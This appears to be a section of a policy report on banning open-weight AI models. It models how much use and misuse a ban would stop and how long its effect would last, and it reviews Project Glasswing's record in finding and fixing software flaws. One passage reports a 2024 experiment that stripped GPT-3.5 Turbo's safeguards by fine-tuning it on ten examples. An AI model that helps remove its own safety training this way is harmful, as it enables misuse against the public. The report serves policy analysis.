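In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland followed in April. A member can leave six months after giving notice. The three Baltic countries had left by the end of December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and does not let a country complete its withdrawal while it is at war.

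The five countries left the mine ban because the threat they faced had changed, though mines were still as dangerous to civilians as before. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines on a huge scale, and its neighbours concluded that they could no longer safely give up a weapon that Russia kept. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus.

The treaty still binds more than 150 countries, but many of them have no hostile neighbour and give up little by staying. The five departures are better evidence of how a ban holds when members have to give up more to keep it. An agreement to withdraw powerful open-weight models would come under similar strain if one country with a major developer stayed out, because members would worry that rivals were gaining an advantage.

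Destroying the old mines slowed the reversal. Finland had destroyed about a million after joining the treaty in 2012, so it had to make or buy new ones. A government could reverse the withdrawal of an AI model much faster, since one surviving copy of the weights could supply every user again within days. To make the withdrawal last, it would have to rely more on the terms of the agreement, such as a longer notice period or a requirement to show other members evidence of a new threat.

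### Facebook's return to face recognition

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop recognising people in photos and delete its face templates for more than a billion users. A template is a set of numbers describing a face that a computer can compare with the numbers from a new picture. The company, newly renamed Meta, cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, who had accused the company of collecting their face data without proper consent.

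In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again. It compared faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures to catch fraudsters who used their images. It also let users locked out of their accounts prove their identity with a video of themselves. Meta extended these tools to Britain and the EU in March 2025, and by early 2026 it was reportedly planning to let wearers of its smart glasses identify the people they were looking at.

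The purpose had changed from suggesting names for holiday photos, a minor convenience, to stopping fraud, a benefit that Meta could defend to regulators. Meta also said that it would delete the face data after each comparison instead of keeping a permanent template for every user. Smart glasses added a commercial reason to bring back face recognition, since it could make the glasses more useful to the wearer. That use would affect strangers who had never agreed to be recognised, so the legal objections from 2021 remain.

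Meta could easily return to facial recognition. It had deleted the templates, but it kept its expertise and the recognition software it had developed, and users' photos remained on Facebook, so it could make new templates whenever it wanted. It had also acted by choice, so no one had to lift an order. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum the same year was harder to reverse because it was legally binding and covered the models as well as the data.

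## Estimating what a ban would achieve

A ban on one open-weight model will stop some people from using it but not others. To estimate the total reduction in use, a government can divide its users into groups, multiply each group's share of use by the fraction that would stop, and add the results. It should then make the same estimate for harmful use alone, because the two answers can be very different.

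### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real model.

| Group | Share of all use | Fraction that stops | Use that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of hosted services | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Companies running their own copy | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Individuals running their own copy | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Determined misusers | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 84.35% |

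The ban ends about 84% of all use, but only 5% of determined misuse. Hosted services and companies, the groups that Mollick's proposal targets, account for nearly all of the reduction. Stopping 20% of determined misuse instead of 5% would raise the total only from 84.35% to 84.5%. A minister could therefore truthfully announce that a ban had ended most use of a model even if it had done almost nothing to prevent attacks.

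The 1% covers only determined misusers. Casual misusers belong to the other groups, which a ban affects more. Suppose 60% of the people who write fraudulent messages with the model use a hosted service, 30% run their own copy at home, and 10% are determined criminals. With the same fractions as before, the ban stops 57% + 6% + 0.5% = 63.5% of this use.

Some of these people will commit the same fraud with another model. If half of those who stop find one that works as well, the ban prevents only about 32% of the fraud. The other model could even be a hosted one. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. A provider that notices this can at least close the account.

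These percentages also need a baseline, which is the harm the model does without a ban. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models, but it is a fairly weak one, because victims may take months to notice a break-in and often cannot tell which model the attacker used. Still, a government that proposes a ban should be able to say what harm it expects to prevent.

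### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has measured most of these fractions, so a government should try several values for each and see which ones change the answer. The British piracy blocks give some idea of how many people stop visiting a blocked service, but not of how many would delete a file they already have.

| Illustrative case | All use that ends | Determined misuse that ends |
|---|---|---|
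| The original example | 84% | 5% |
| Only half of hosted use stops | 53% | 5% |
| A small model, with individuals making up 49% of use and hosted services 30% | 54% | 5% |
| A ban in one country, which has 40% of each kind of use | 34% | 2% |
| A model too large for private hardware | 92% | 50% |

In the last case, hosted services account for 85% of use, companies 14%, individuals none and determined misusers 1%. Misusers now have to rent a server, so the example assumes that the ban stops 50% of them instead of 5%. That may be too high, because some misusers would rent abroad or conceal what they run. But model size clearly matters more to determined misuse than any other assumption in the table.

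This advantage fades as hardware improves and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. An estimate for a very large model therefore needs updating at least yearly, and sooner if someone publishes a small derivative with the same dangerous ability.

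### How long the effect lasts

A ban has its full effect only between the day when enforcement works and the day when people can get an equally capable model elsewhere. If an equal model appears five months after the government announces the ban, and enforcement takes three months, the ban has two months of effect:

months of effect = months until an equal model appears − months needed for enforcement

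A ban achieves nothing if it takes longer to enforce than an equally capable model takes to appear. Five months is a realistic estimate of that replacement time, since GLM-5.3 took slightly less to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

In the original example, the ban stops 5% of determined misuse for two months, which is equivalent to stopping all of it for about three days. If the model were too large for private hardware, the ban's effect over the same two months would be equivalent to stopping all determined misuse for one month.

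The ban lasts longer if governments also control the next release. Suppose a second, equally capable model appears in month 5 and a third in month 10.

| What governments do about the second model | When the capability is restricted | Months of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Months 3 to 5 | 2 |
| Ban it after release, again taking three months | Months 3 to 5 and 8 to 10 | 4 |
| Stop its developer from publishing the weights | Months 3 to 10 | 7 |

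Controlling the second model before publication adds five months, while banning it afterwards adds only two. Controlling it before publication also means misusers have no copies of it to save. But this requires power over the developer, which the American government does not have if the developer is Chinese.

A Chinese developer has publicly justified delaying the release of open weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay lasted two weeks, so repeating it would add only half a month to the ban's effect.

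Each further round would probably be harder to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Few companies can build the most advanced model at any given time, but the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly, so governments have to watch ever more people to keep it restricted. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

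### The dispute over leaky bans

MacCarthy thinks a leaky ban, which most users obey but determined users can evade, can still protect the public, and compares it with gun control. Many countries have banned guns and become safer, despite opponents' warnings that only outlaws would have guns. The proposed ban would cover only open-weight models that fail a mandatory safety assessment. Without the ban, developers could ignore a failure, and the assessment would achieve little.

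The gun comparison is imperfect, since police can seize a gun and its owner can't copy it. MacCarthy also mentions copyright infringement, which is closer to model weights. Britain's larger blocks of piracy websites led some people to pay for films instead.

Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards services that nobody inspects, and argues that this could "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". Poorer countries would suffer most. Many have no data centres with suitable chips, but their governments and companies can download small open-weight models and adapt them to local needs on ordinary servers. Without these models, they would depend more on foreign providers and have to send their data to those providers.

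Neither author gives numbers, but their arguments imply different inputs for the estimate.

| Input | MacCarthy's argument | Gomes's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who stop | Most, because companies avoid illegal products | Fewer, because some move to hidden or foreign services |
| Determined misusers who stop | Some, because they need websites or cloud companies that US law can reach | Few, because they can run copies privately |
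| Harm from people who continue | Roughly unchanged | Greater, because fewer people can monitor them |
| Use abroad | Manageable if China cooperates | Likely to grow |
| Lost benefits | Limited, because safe models stay legal | Large, especially in poorer countries |

The third input, how much more damage the remaining use does, can turn a ban's benefit into a net harm. Suppose a ban stops 30% of harmful use, but the remaining 70% does 20% more damage because it is harder to detect. Total damage then falls by 16%, because 70 × 1.2 = 84. If the ban stops only 5% of harmful use, the same increase raises total damage by 14%, because 95 × 1.2 = 114.

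An increase that large is unlikely among determined misusers who already run their own copies, since nobody was monitoring them before the ban. Gomes's concern applies mainly to people who leave a monitored service. A government can test this concern by asking hosting companies how much misuse of the model they currently detect. If they detect very little, a ban that pushes that use elsewhere loses little oversight.

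A ban's effect on poorer countries depends on the size of the model. If Hugging Face deleted a small model that runs on an ordinary server, a health ministry without modern chips could lose something valuable. It would lose much less from a ban on a model the size of Kimi K3, which it probably could not run.

The two positions partly overlap. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to imposing them without a supervised alternative. MacCarthy accepts that a national ban leaves a gap abroad, and suggests making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give China a reason to cooperate. A narrow ban on a very dangerous model, with affordable access to a monitored substitute, would address many of both authors' concerns.

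### Counting the benefits lost

Most of the 84% of use that ends in the example is a loss, because it includes customer service, programming, research and security work that did no harm. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes cheap models that run on people's own devices and look for phishing messages or signs of a break-in. A subscription to a leading hosted model can cost $200 a month, far too much to protect billions of devices. Stout also counts weaker competition as a drawback.

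Many users will find a substitute, so less than 84% of use will be lost. If nine-tenths of that 84% moves to a model that works as well, 8.4% of the original use disappears. The people who move have to spend time or money switching, even if the ban soon stops having any effect.

Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $50,000 on switching, or $50 million in total. If the ban's effect lasts two months, each month of effect costs $25 million. If governments also stop the next release and the effect lasts seven months, each month costs about $7 million, provided the companies do not have to switch again. Whether either price is reasonable depends on how much harm the ban prevents in a month. A government should also consider who pays, because a large company can absorb $50,000 much more easily than a clinic or a volunteer project.

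*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of the website software Drupal, proposes a strict test for blocking a model's release. The government should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking the release would reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or website. As of July 2026, the author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level of danger, but expected one to do so eventually.

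This test suits a ban on publication, which could prevent a permanent loss of control. The second condition would be much harder to meet for a ban on a model that people have already downloaded. Another problem with the test, which NTIA acknowledged, is that clear evidence may come only after the release.

### What to do with the delay

Stout writes that export controls gain time at best, and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time. The same is true of a ban, which would only postpone the harm if it gained two months and nobody used them to prepare.

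Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period that starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when anyone can get it. Toner opposes trying to keep such abilities restricted forever, because that would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. But governments can lengthen the buffer, either by delaying wide access for a limited time or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. They should then use that time to make attacks less damaging.

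To defend against hacking, Toner suggests helping power and water companies improve their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner offers these as rough ideas, not as expert recommendations.

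Defensive measures take very different amounts of time. A government might buy masks or require DNA companies to screen their orders within months, especially if it had already prepared the contracts and rules. Developing a vaccine that works against many viruses could take years. A ban that works for two months is therefore most useful when defenders are close to completing a measure.

Toner's argument covers misuse by people, but not the danger that advanced AI systems might escape human control. Toner is less confident that society could adapt to that danger in time.

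### Project Glasswing's record

Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of whether defenders can use a delay. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave about 50 partners access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. At the time, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights were available about three months later.

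Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most partners' fixes are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws remain.

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Many companies rely on this software, but small groups of volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives these figures for 2 November.

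| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unfixed flaws may not be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review. A fix also protects only people who install it.

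Critics consider this a poor result. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in the meantime.

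*Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, explains why the two counts of repaired flaws differ. VulnCheck's count of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the count of 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows that maintainers have released. The higher count is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count most of the reported flaws remain open. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone.

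VulnCheck has a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The firms that reviewed Anthropic's findings confirmed 94% of those they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total, so maintainers can infer little from that rate about the unchecked reports.

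VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders may have fixed many of these flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

### When defences fall behind

The main reply to Toner is that defences may not be ready when the delay ends. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. Project Glasswing's buffer was too short. VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in the ledger on 8 September, less than two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public. That is an undercount, but attackers could clearly download a model with similar abilities before maintainers had dealt with most of what Mythos Preview had found.

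In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The slow steps are checking a flaw, writing a fix and getting people to install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's own capacity to check findings as a bottleneck. Some maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly.

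Anthropic found in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. By November it had sent 680 projects an average of about 7.5 reports each. If a project's volunteers spent two weeks on every report, one after another, they would need 15 weeks. The ban in the worked example would give them less than nine weeks. Many reports will need less work, but volunteers also have other commitments.

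Organisations that control their own code can fix security problems faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, the company fixed almost 30 times as many problems in its own systems as it had counted fixed in open-source projects. The two totals cover different kinds of problems, but Anthropic can assign engineers to fix its own systems, while it can only ask open-source volunteers for help.

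Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic is making it because AI makes it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw. Secrecy gives less protection when attackers can find the flaw themselves, but Anthropic may publish details before a project with a long queue has a fix.

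A delay can still be useful when progress is slow, because a fix keeps working after attackers get a better model. Even a few hundred repairs have lasting value if they are in widely used software. Defenders also need good models to make these repairs, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. A ban should therefore let security teams keep using the model, or give them another at least as good.

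A government can pay maintainers and help power companies install updates whether or not it bans anything. When it estimates the benefit of a ban, it should therefore count only the additional repairs that defenders could finish in the extra time. If paying maintainers would produce more repairs than a two-month ban would, the government should do that first.
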